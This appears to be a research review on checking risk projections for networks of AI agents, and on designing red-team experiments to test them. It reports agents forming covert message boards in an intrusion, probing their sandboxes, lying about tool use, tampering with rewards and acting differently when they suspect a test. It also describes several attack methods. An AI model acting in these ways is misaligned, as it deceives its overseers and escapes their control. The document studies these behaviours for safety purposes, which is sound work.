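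Norms can also reduce harm. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset but first asked the board for consent, and METR reports that ethical constraints stopped the plan. On 13 July, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically after one agent had accidentally impersonated another. Signing messages, like the privacy manifesto on Microsoft's internal platform, could lower an attack's success rate partway through a test. However, at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

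### Six failures that an independent estimate leaves out

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, describe six ways agents can fail together even when one organisation controls them all. The last column of the table gives the assumption that excludes each one from a simple static estimate.

| Failure | What happens | What the static estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
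| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's errors spread and grow stronger across the network | An error by one agent leaves the others' error rates unchanged |
| Communication failures | Agents misread messages, lose information or get stuck in loops | Every message arrives complete and has its intended effect |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs | Agents fail independently |
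| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce each other's mistakes instead of checking them | A second agent provides a separate check |
| Deficient theory of mind | Agents act on wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do | Coordination never breaks down |
| Mixed motives | Each agent pursues its own objective sensibly, but the joint result is poor | The system's result is the sum of the agents' separate results |

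The list is useful for checking a model, but the intrusion doesn't fit it neatly. Reid and colleagues deal mainly with unreliable agents, not with capable ones that evade control. An analyst at OpenAI could also have skipped the list, because the company had not set up these agents as a multi-agent system; the agents created the network themselves. Their motives also differed from those in the last row. METR noticed no agents that used others' work without contributing, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

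*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, describes the intrusion and was written by one of the investigators. The scale may have been hard to foresee, but the mechanism was visible earlier. OpenAI says an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board in late May. A modeller who had seen those logs could have added communication between supposedly isolated agents to the projection before the July evaluation began.

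### When a simple model is good enough

Ozer and colleagues recommend using their model to choose between controls, and a firm that only wants to do that may not need any of these additions. A simple model will still rank the designs correctly if interaction between agents raises every design's risk by the same factor. It is also easier to inspect than a detailed simulation and requires fewer unmeasured inputs.

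The defence fails if the missing mechanism affects the designs unequally. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of passing each of five stages in design A, and a 55% chance in design B. A simple model projects a risk of 3.1% for A and 5.0% for B, so the firm chooses A. But if all of A's controls depend on one configuration file, and a fault in that file has the effect described above, A's true risk is 7.7%. If B's controls are independent, its risk stays at 5.0%, and the firm has chosen the worse design.

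A ranking can also be wrong because a control changes what agents try to do. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings more often during training when the tools or internet access they expected were missing. Suppose stronger isolation cuts an escape attempt's chance of success from 10% to 4%, but leads the agent to try three times instead of once. The chance of an escape then rises from 10% to 11.5%. The containment model can't produce this result, because in its equations stronger isolation can only lower the risk.

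The ranking omits some options. Ozer and colleagues recommend fresh infrastructure for every run and a ban on communication between sessions. Both seem well suited to preventing another message board, but neither is a variable in their simulation, and neither is evaluator separation.

Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether a control is worth its cost. Suppose an incident would cost a firm $10 million, and a control that costs $50,000 a year would halve the risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the control saves $100,000 a year on average and is worth buying. If the risk is 0.2%, it saves only $10,000.

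## Has any projection been checked against what happened?

Comparing projections with real outcomes would expose many of these errors, but few studies of AI systems have done so. The published checks differ mainly in how easily the projection could have failed. The most demanding ones require modellers to fix their projections before they see the results.

### Simulators with no outside check

Some developers say they have not compared their projections with what happened. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) describes a simulated computer network in which one attacking program faces three defending ones. These programs learn by trial and error and are not language models. The software comes with 342 automated tests, and the same random seed always reproduces the same run. These features help verify that the software works as designed, but Jankowski says the simulated dynamics remain unvalidated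 against real network data or live red teaming.

In one comparison, a scripted attacker that began by scanning the network compromised 2.3 machines on average, while an attacker that skipped the scan compromised none. The simulator's rules require a scan before this kind of attack can work, so the result follows from the rules and is not evidence about real networks.

Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026), in *The MAL Simulator*, had a better opportunity to check their projections, because they based their scenarios on data from an emulated network in a cyber range. That network was too slow to train programs on directly, so they trained attackers and defenders in the simulator, but they did not then test them on the network. They also did little to compare the simulator's predictions with the network's behaviour, explaining that a proper comparison would be a major project with little precedent.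 Their finding that trained defenders do much worse against a trained attacker has therefore been shown only in the simulator.

### Matching a framework to known failures

In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose software that allows an agent's action only if the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly exceeds the estimated risk. That risk cannot be observed directly and has three parts: drift in the agent's behaviour, bias between groups of people, and harm that appears only when several harmless-looking actions add up.

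To support the framework, they judged how well the software would cover each of the eleven failures in *Agents of Chaos*. They rated coverage high for two, partial for eight and low for one. The low rating was for collaboration between agents, because the software monitors each agent separately.

This exercise could hardly have refuted the framework. Marín and Chaudhary knew the cases in advance, graded their own design, and did not run the software on the agents' logs. A grade of "partial" is also easy to get. An impersonation attack gets it because the agent's behaviour may drift after the attacker has already taken control. The framework also allows a fourth part to be added if a failure fits none of the existing three.

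They make a falsifiable prediction that an agent without adaptive controls will break at least one safety limit within hundreds of operations after its behaviour first shifts. They support this timescale partly with another simulation, in which performance began to decline after a median of 73 interactions. They leave quantitative testing to later work.

### A comparison between unlike rates

Ozer and colleagues compared their modelled figure of 2.498% for weak controls with the 0.137% rate of reward tampering that Denison and colleagues observed. They take this to suggest that the modelled range isn't "off by orders of magnitude in either direction".

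But the 18-fold gap is more than one order of magnitude. Chance can't explain it, since the experiment's 95% interval runs from about 0.10% to 0.18%. Ozer and colleagues also didn't say in advance how large a gap would count against the model.

The gap is hard to interpret because the settings differ. The experimenters say they deliberately gave the models escalating opportunities to tamper, while the weak-controls case represents ordinary conditions. That should make the experimental rate higher, but it is lower. This may be partly because the experiment dates from 2024, while the containment model assumes a highly capable agent.

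The result also depends on which of the model's figures is compared with the experiment. The projection for layered controls, 0.301%, is about twice the experimental rate. The model's reward-hacking stage is closer to what the experiment measured, but its average-case probability of 36% is about 260 times the experimental rate. With so many possible comparisons and no agreed limit on how far a projection could be from the result, almost any experimental result would have looked compatible with some part of the model.

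### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A better check is to hide some of the data from the forecaster. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They studied dangerous replies that may never appear in testing, because a developer may test a thousand queries before release and then serve billions.

Their method starts by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that fails once may still work one time in a thousand. They convert each probability p into a score:

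ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, then

ln S = aψ + b

which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. They then extend the line to the point where S is 1/n, which gives a forecast for the most dangerous of n queries.

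Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Between these points, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On the fitted line, it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The most dangerous of 10,000 queries would therefore elicit the behavior about 4.6% of the time, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 13%.

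Risk can also build up across many queries that are each very unlikely to produce the behaviour. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

#### How the forecasts performed

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

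The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or about fifty-fold. If that average covers the same set of forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small. In a smaller, more realistic test that sampled full replies, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would work in more than half of attempts.

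These tests could have refuted the assumption about the shape of the tail, but they couldn't show whether the forecasts hold in a real deployment, because the held-out queries came from the same generator as the test queries. Jones and colleagues assume that the mix of queries stays the same and that attackers don't adapt, though they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt.

### Simulated and real customers at a bank

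*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares a simulation with real use. The researchers work at Nubank, a digital bank, and at Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator. In the simulator, a language model plays a customer talking to Nubank's card-delivery agent, and the agent's tool calls return made-up results.

The team had transcripts of 8,000 real conversations with four deployed versions of the agent. They used half to set up the simulation and kept the other half for testing. A language model then graded real and simulated conversations for five kinds of failure, such as mishandling a request for a replacement card.

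The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the two in the middle, so it got five of the six pairwise comparisons right. A random ranking would do at least as well one time in six, so four versions are too few to show much. The correlation of 0.74 between simulated and real scores was also calculated from only four points. A simpler simulator, which improvised customers without a detailed plan, did clearly worse and ranked the best version last.

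The simulation's absolute figures were less accurate. The worst version's failure score was 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in production. Simulated customers also wrote much more than real ones. In 89% of real conversations, the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22% of simulated conversations.

Nubank then used simulation to choose an expanded agent and tested it against the old one on live customers. The share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 4.9 percentage points. The live test could have shown that the choice was wrong, so this result is useful evidence for the simulation. But the team didn't forecast the size of the gain, and the versions rejected in simulation never went live, so nobody knows whether one of them would have done better.

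The simulation deliberately stops at the tool boundary, so the agent can ask to change an address, but no real system carries out the change. Alcobaça and colleagues say this leaves backend behaviour, delays, stored state and side effects untested. The limit is reasonable for customer service but serious for security. AgentWorm depended on a changed configuration file that survived a restart, and the OpenAI agents communicated through a flaw in a package server. A simulation with invented tool results would include these mechanisms only if somebody had already thought of them.

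### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made the most demanding check in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They work at OpenAI and tested the company's own models. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply.

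Graders running on GPT-5 Thinking checked each simulated reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and false claims about tool results. The share of replies showing each kind became the forecast for the new model. After release, the team ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

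The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed the forecasts before anyone looked at the production results. The table gives a selection, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
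| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

#### How close were the rates?

Across 20 behaviours and three releases, the 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that separates common behaviours from rare ones would also correlate well. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88, and copying the GPT-5.2 rates would have given 0.87. The median error was about a factor of 1.5 for both methods.

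The team had registered two comparisons in advance, one with this "no change" baseline and one with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The team converted results on those prompts into expected production rates by fitting them to data from past models.

The team registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone saw the outcomes. It later found and corrected two errors in the baselines. The table gives p-values, the chance of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

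| Stage | Against no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before outcomes were known | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with the baselines corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts the team made before release did not clearly beat either baseline. Williams and colleagues accept that the final results don't support an advantage over the no-change baseline, and that the 0.047 result isn't confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

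A few common behaviours largely decided the overall score. If fabricated facts were excluded, the simulation would have scored better on average than the no-change baseline. It still failed to beat the baseline on the full set, but 20 behaviours in one release are too few to settle much.

#### Large and small changes

A developer may care more about whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues looked at behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the 13 cases where they could compare the two methods, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where the test prompts never produced a failure in any model and so gave no direction. Across all 20 behaviours, simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of such changes.

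For smaller changes, the advantage disappeared. Simulation got 8 of 14 directions right and Challenging Prompts got 9, which is close to guessing.

The same split appears in the rate forecasts for GPT-5.4. Simulation beat the no-change baseline for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Grouping behaviours by how much they changed favours simulation in the first group and the baseline in the second, because the error of a no-change forecast is the size of the change. A developer also can't know before release which group a behaviour will fall into.

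Simulation is still useful for warning of changes, which a baseline that always forecasts no change can't do. In this case, the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple.

#### The calculator-hacking miss

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast implied 17 cases per million replies, but production had 352, or 21 times as many. The rate was also forecast to fall to less than a sixth of GPT-5.2's, but it tripled instead.

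To find the cause, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The model and the kind of conversation now matched production, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older conversations, which isolated the effect of changes in what users asked.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest remaining error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking miss. The team suspects that a difference between its sampling software and the production system caused this miss, and says it has since fixed the problem. It offered that explanation after the miss, so only a new forecast can confirm it.

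The two kinds of error can also cancel out. If the environment halves a rate and a change in users' requests doubles it, the forecast will look perfect even though it missed both effects. An accurate total is therefore weaker evidence than an accurate forecast for each part.

Rates also changed within a single deployment. For the typical behaviour, they varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although updates to the system's instructions may explain some of this. A forecast can therefore be wrong because the rate changed after the model's release.

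#### Errors that the comparison could not reveal

The forecast and the outcome both rely on the same graders. If the graders miss half of all lies about tools in both, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. The team had checked the graders in earlier work, but agreement between the forecast and observed rates adds no evidence that the graders are accurate.

Simulations can also miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the bias this introduces.

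The main results also cover only ordinary ChatGPT use, excluding business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The team studied Codex separately, using about 120,000 records of employees' work. Another model simulated the tool results, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. With the basic set-up, a judging model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the tool simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services.

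This tests whether the simulation looks real to a model, which is a weaker test than checking its forecasts. The team also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but not the actual rates that followed.

### What carries over to networks of agents under attack

Replaying real records has a clear advantage for red teaming because the replays are harder to recognize as tests. A detector model labeled at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations, and the rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones. Models that can't tell they are being tested have less reason to behave differently, which reduces a problem that Nagaraj and Lee raised about measured hazards.

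A firm could also run the same diagnostic before forecasting how a new agent will behave, by replaying its current agent on that agent's own records. If the simulation can't reproduce rates the firm already knows, the firm has no basis for trusting the forecast for the new agent. A no-change baseline also takes little work, since last month's incident count is often available, and it may be hard to beat.

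Outsiders without access to private records face larger forecasting errors. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. None of these tests has used a comparable public collection of multi-agent traffic.

#### An attacker chooses the inputs

Replay weights each message by how often ordinary users send it, but an attacker looks for a message that works and sends it again. In the worked example above, 99% of queries succeed less than 0.1% of the time, but the worst of 100,000 succeeds 13% of the time. An attacker who found that query would have a 75% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and the average rate in normal traffic would not show this.

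The extreme-value method covers the worst query, but only among queries of the kind already tested. Attackers can invent a new kind, as Xu and colleagues did with an attack that far outperformed the older methods. A line fitted to the older attacks would have provided no information about the new one.

#### Agents change one another

Replay keeps the earlier part of each conversation fixed. This is a modest simplification in a chat with one person, and in preliminary experiments Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. In a network, however, the recorded messages from other agents were replies to the old agent. If the new agent writes something different, its neighbours would answer differently, then their neighbours would too, and the record soon stops matching what would happen.

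Small errors can then grow. Suppose a replay underestimates the chance that an agent passes on a harmful instruction by a factor of 1.5, the median error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts. If the same error occurs at each of five hops, the estimated chance that the instruction gets through all five is too low by a factor of 7.6. The error can also affect whether an attack is projected to die out. At a projected R of 0.8, every outbreak does, but if the true value is 1.5 times higher, R is 1.2 and an attack can spread widely.

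### Has anyone checked a multi-agent projection?

A limited search of the literature up to October 2026 found no study that projected a failure rate or an outbreak for a multi-agent system and then compared the projection with counts from a live system. Such a study may exist, particularly inside a company, but the closest published work does only part of this.

Zhang and colleagues projected an AgentWorm outbreak and also ran relays between real agents. Each agent in the relays had only one target, so they could test whether the attack passes from agent to agent, but not the projected speed or final size of an outbreak. Wu and colleagues have a more detailed theory of spread but lack contact and recovery rates from a running system.

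*Share-Borne AI Virus* counts infections among working assistants in a simulated office but has no projection to compare with those counts. Someone else's projection could be tested against them. The paper also predicts that screening the files of the most widely read agents could prevent a disproportionate share of the spread. Running the same office again with that screening on could prove the prediction wrong.

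## What experiment would test a projection?

A firm could make the missing comparison itself by attacking copies of its own multi-agent system and counting the incidents. Suppose the firm in the opening example wants to test the containment model's projections for weak controls, strong network isolation alone, strong monitoring alone and layered controls. It would need to fix the projections before seeing the results, because otherwise someone could adjust them to match.

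### From frozen projection to unblinding

The analysts first translate each control configuration into model inputs and run the model. They then freeze the code, the inputs, the projected rates and the largest error they would accept. The firm can publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing all of this, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits it, and release the file itself at the end. Readers can then check that nobody changed the file after the hash was published, and the red teams don't see its contents during the test.

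Next, the firm defines an incident precisely enough that two people reading the same logs would agree on whether one occurred. For example, they can check whether an agent signed in to a server outside the firm's network without authorisation, but "an agent affects an outside organisation" is too vague. During the test, the outside server can be a decoy. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend specifying what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue and how often, and the conditions they work under.

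The definition also has to fit the projection. The containment model has no outside attacker, so the red team would test it by setting difficult tasks and leaving tempting shortcuts available. To test a projection about malicious messages, the red team would have to send such messages.

The copies should contain the real agents, tools, permissions and message channels, and the memory the agents have built up in use. After every run, the firm restores the copy to a saved state. If all runs start from the same state, the result may depend on something peculiar to the day it was saved, such as one agent's unusual notes. The firm should therefore save several states and use them equally often in every configuration.

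A computer then assigns the control configurations to runs at random. Otherwise the firm might test weak controls in the first week and layered controls in the last, when the red teams have had more practice, and layered controls would look worse than they are.

The red teams get the same budget of hours, attempts and model calls against each configuration. They don't see the projection, because a team that expects one success in 300 runs may give up sooner than a team that expects one in 40. Ideally, they also don't know which controls they face, although they will often work it out.

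After the runs, reviewers who don't know the configurations decide which runs contained incidents. The firm reveals the configurations and opens the projection only after the reviewers finish.

### Why the unit is the whole system

Each run gives one result, incident or no incident, however many agents take part. Counting the agents separately would exaggerate the evidence, because agents in the same system read the same messages and depend on the same controls. The design effect measures the exaggeration:

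design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of agents per system and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two agents in the same system. With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9. Ten such systems contain 1,000 agents but carry only as much information as 92 independent ones.

Making the systems larger would hardly help, because even with 10,000 agents in each, the ten systems would provide only about as much information as 100 independent agents. Dividing the original 1,000 agents into 100 systems of ten would raise that number to 526, but a firm that deploys 100 agents together can't learn how those 100 behave by testing groups of ten.

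*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested how interaction changes agents, using groups of eight copies of one language model. In some groups, the agents talked in pairs for 30 rounds about how to divide a budget. In others, they received the same briefing documents but didn't talk. Every agent answered a short personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after. The answers shifted about 0.18 points more per trait in the groups that had talked.

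Zheng and colleagues counted each group as one observation. In one of their two scenarios, all eight groups that talked shifted more than any of the five that didn't. There are 1,287 ways to choose five groups out of 13, and only the actual one gives so large a difference, so the p-value is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. The firm can use the same test on its runs, but with three runs in each of two configurations, the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, however many agents each run contains.

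Conversation may not have been the main cause of the shift. Agents that worked alone with the same number of model calls shifted about three quarters as much, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The 0.18 is a shift in the average, not a correlation, so it can't serve as ρ in the formula. The firm has to estimate ρ from its own runs, or avoid needing it by analysing only whole runs.

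### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends on which two configurations the firm wants to tell apart. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm, each configuration needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs, where p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates. The table applies this to the rates that Ozer and colleagues projected.

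| Comparison | Projected rates | Runs per configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Weak and layered controls | 2.498% and 0.301% | 445 |
| Weak controls and monitoring alone | 2.498% and 1.093% | 1,400 |
| Isolation alone and monitoring alone | 1.868% and 1.093% | 3,800 |
| Weak controls and isolation alone | 2.498% and 1.868% | 8,400 |

The comparison that needs the fewest runs would be based on about 11 incidents with weak controls and one with layered controls. The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when counts are this small, so the firm should plan a few more. Comparing isolation with monitoring is a harder test of the model, because that ranking depends on the chosen weights.

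All these figures assume independent runs. If each red team carries out ten runs and outcomes within a team have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45 and the number of runs needed rises from 445 to about 645.

The firm may care less about ranking the configurations than about whether the incident rate under layered controls is low enough. If it sees no incidents in n runs, the "rule of three" gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/n on the true rate. For 1,000 runs, that limit is about 0.3%, which is also the projected rate, so seeing no incidents would suggest that the projection was, if anything, too high.

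If the firm would accept any risk below 1%, 300 runs without an incident would be enough. But a system with a true rate of 0.301% would have at least one incident in 300 runs about 60% of the time, and would then fail the test even though its risk is acceptable. The firm could instead do 920 runs and accept up to four incidents. A system with a true rate of 0.301% would then pass about 85% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% only about 5% of the time.

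### Testing one stage at a time

Thousands of full runs may cost more than the firm can afford. Ozer and colleagues suggest calibrating individual stages in a cyber range, a closed network built for practice attacks. Trials of single stages can also test the frozen projection if it includes a probability for each stage. The team starts some runs at each stage, with the earlier stages already complete, counts how many pass, and multiplies the five pass rates.

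In the average case under layered controls, 200 trials at each stage, or 1,000 in total, would estimate the overall probability of 0.23% with a standard error of about a quarter of that value. The team would need about 7,100 full runs to reach the same precision, and each full run takes longer than a stage trial.

Unrealistic starting points can distort the result. In the earlier example of a shared cause, the chance of passing each stage averaged 50%, but it was 90% in the tenth of runs that had a misconfiguration. A team that builds a fresh starting point for each stage would measure a 50% chance of passing each of the five stages and calculate a risk of 3.1%, when the actual risk is 7.7%. The actual risk is higher because runs with the misconfiguration are more likely to survive. They make up 63% of the runs that reach the fifth stage, which raises the chance of passing that stage to 73%.

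A smaller set of full runs would expose the mistake. In 160 full runs, the team would expect five incidents if the stages were independent, but the misconfiguration would produce about 12. If the team treats ten or more incidents as a warning, it will get a false alarm about 3% of the time and detect the problem nearly 80% of the time. A mismatch shows that the stages depend on one another or that the starting points were unrealistic, and the team may be able to tell which from the logs of the full runs.

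The team can avoid artificial starting points by saving the states of real runs. The software in *AgentWorld* (2026) does something similar in simulation, saving the state at several points in one complete run and, by default, starting eight new runs from each point. These new runs all share one history, so the firm would have to save states from many separate runs to represent the misconfiguration in the right proportion.

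Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, found that starting conditions can strongly affect how agents behave. They rebuilt the July intrusion as four steps in separate test environments and ran each step 64 times. In one step, an agent with an impossible task could ask other agents for help. How often it asked depended strongly on the notes that other agents appeared to have left, and Slocum and colleagues don't know what notes were present in the real incident. Telling the agent in one sentence that it had been trained to collaborate also made it ask much more often. Multiplying the rates from the four steps would therefore not give the probability of another such intrusion.

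### Counting infections in separate copies

To test a projection of how an attack spreads, testers infect one agent in each of many separate copies of the system, using a harmless marker in place of a damaging instruction. They then count how many other agents that agent infects directly before its own infection ends. They have to include copies in which the attack dies out by chance, since repeating those runs until the attack spreads would inflate R.

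The number of copies testers need depends on how unevenly agents spread the attack. If an agent infects R others on average, with a dispersion parameter k, the variance is R + R²/k. To estimate an R of 2 to within 0.5, testers need about 31 copies if infections follow a Poisson distribution. They need about 200 if k is 0.37, the lowest value measured in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, and about 650 if k is 0.1.

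Choosing the first agent at random can understate R, because well-connected agents are more likely to catch an attack and can pass it to more agents. Suppose a tenth of the agents have 20 contacts each and the rest have two. A randomly chosen agent has 3.8 contacts on average, but an agent reached through a randomly chosen contact has about 11.5, including the agent that infected it. Testers should therefore also count the infections caused by the agents that the first one infects.

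### Attackers with different skill and persistence

A measured attack success rate depends on the attackers as well as the system. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to write attacks on agents with tools. Letting the model reason before writing raised its success rate from 17.6% to 25.5% against agents running on GPT-5 and from 23.3% to 36.8% against those on o4-mini. Further training on successful attacks more than doubled the small model's success rate, surpassing that of a model about 80 times its size.

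Using failed attempts to guide later ones also helps. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, trained an attacking model by measuring how far each attempt pushed the agent towards the harmful action, even if the attempt failed. In a simulated workplace chat system, the attacking model succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best existing automated method. Slocum and colleagues let a model review each wave of attempts and suggest ideas for the next. Without this review, reaching an 80% chance of producing the rarest of their four behaviours took 2.2 times as much computing power.

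The number of attempts can matter even more. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one method had 392 attempts at each goal and the other had one. They also repeated requests up to 50 times with no special attack method and the model's randomness set high. Llama 2 7B complied at least once with 83% of the requests.

Equal budgets make the configurations comparable but don't show what a more determined attacker could do, so the firm should record the success rate at several levels of effort, such as after one, ten and 100 attempts. It should also let red teams adapt within a run. If the teams carry lessons from one run to the next, the runs are no longer independent, and the firm has to treat each team's whole campaign as one cluster.

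Zhu and Yang point out that a low success rate can also reflect weak agents, so the firm should report how often the same agents complete ordinary work.

### The wording of the instructions

Red teams with equal skill and budgets may still get different results because organisers instruct them differently. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including length, examples and definitions of harm. They then rewrote instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions. They gave each version to the same attacking model and used the resulting attacks on five target models, making 22,500 attacks in total.

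About 20,800 attacks gave usable results. The attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm, 15.1% compared with 18.7%. The success rate was 18.0% for short instructions, 14.9% for medium-length ones and 19.2% for long ones. Against GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only about 5% when they named a particular kind.

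Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions account for nearly as much of the variation in success as the choice of target model. But they count the type of harm as part of the instructions, and it changes what the attackers ask for, not only how the organisers word the request. The evidence on examples and definitions is also weaker than 20,800 results suggest, because it comes from comparing only five source texts, each of which either had them or didn't, and which differed in other ways too. The targets were models replying to prompts, not networks of agents.

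The firm should still publish its instructions and use the same ones for every configuration, which takes little effort. If it also rotates several versions at random, it can measure how much the absolute rate depends on the wording. If the rate is 14% with one version and 22% with another, the firm should report both.

### Agents that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to say whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Because the models were asked directly, the scores don't measure how often they consider the question unprompted.

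The effect of suspecting a test on agents' behaviour varies. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models controlling simulated robots, 24% of episodes were unsafe when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash voiced suspicion of a test, compared with 39% when it didn't. The difference may partly reflect which tasks aroused suspicion. A better test is to choose at random which agents are told that they are being evaluated. *HarvestBench* (2026), a game in which an agent can pay to avoid killing animals, told some agents this. Sonnet 5's share of harmful choices fell from 19% to 10%, while Haiku 4.5's didn't change significantly.

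Suspecting a test had different effects in other studies. In the multi-agent simulation of *Trilemma* (2026), it made no difference to whether the two agents studied deceived others. Slocum and colleagues describe a case in which GLM 5.2 decided it was taking a constructed test of its abilities, which led it to try hacks outside its task. The firm therefore can't correct for test recognition by raising every measured rate by the same factor.

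It can measure the problem, though. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model voiced suspicion in safety tests and in real traffic. A large gap would suggest that the tests look artificial. A small gap is less informative, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that don't reason before answering voiced such suspicion less than 1% of the time.

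The firm can also use the *HarvestBench* method and tell the agents in some randomly chosen runs that they are in a test. If the incident rate changes sharply, the firm knows that the realism of its copies matters and should build them from real records where it can. It should compare those copies with real records written by the same family of models, because Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a real transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed.

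### Mistakes by automated judges

With thousands of runs, the firm will probably use a language model to look for incidents. Chouldechova and colleagues show how the judge's mistakes affect the result:

measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here t is the share of real incidents that the judge detects, and f is the share of clean runs in which it wrongly reports one. When incidents are rare, f matters most. Suppose the judge detects 90% of incidents and raises a false alarm in 1% of clean runs. A true rate of 0.301% would appear as 1.27%, and a true rate of 2.498% as 3.22%. The configurations' true rates differ by a factor of about eight, but their measured rates would differ by a factor of only about 2.5.

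The firm can solve the formula for the true rate, but only if it knows f very accurately. From a measured rate of 1.27%, it would calculate 0.41% if it took f to be 0.9%, and 0.19% if it took f to be 1.1%. It is safer to have people check every run the judge flags, along with a random sample of the others to estimate how many incidents the judge misses. Where possible, the firm should define an incident by a record that needs no interpretation, such as a login at the decoy server.

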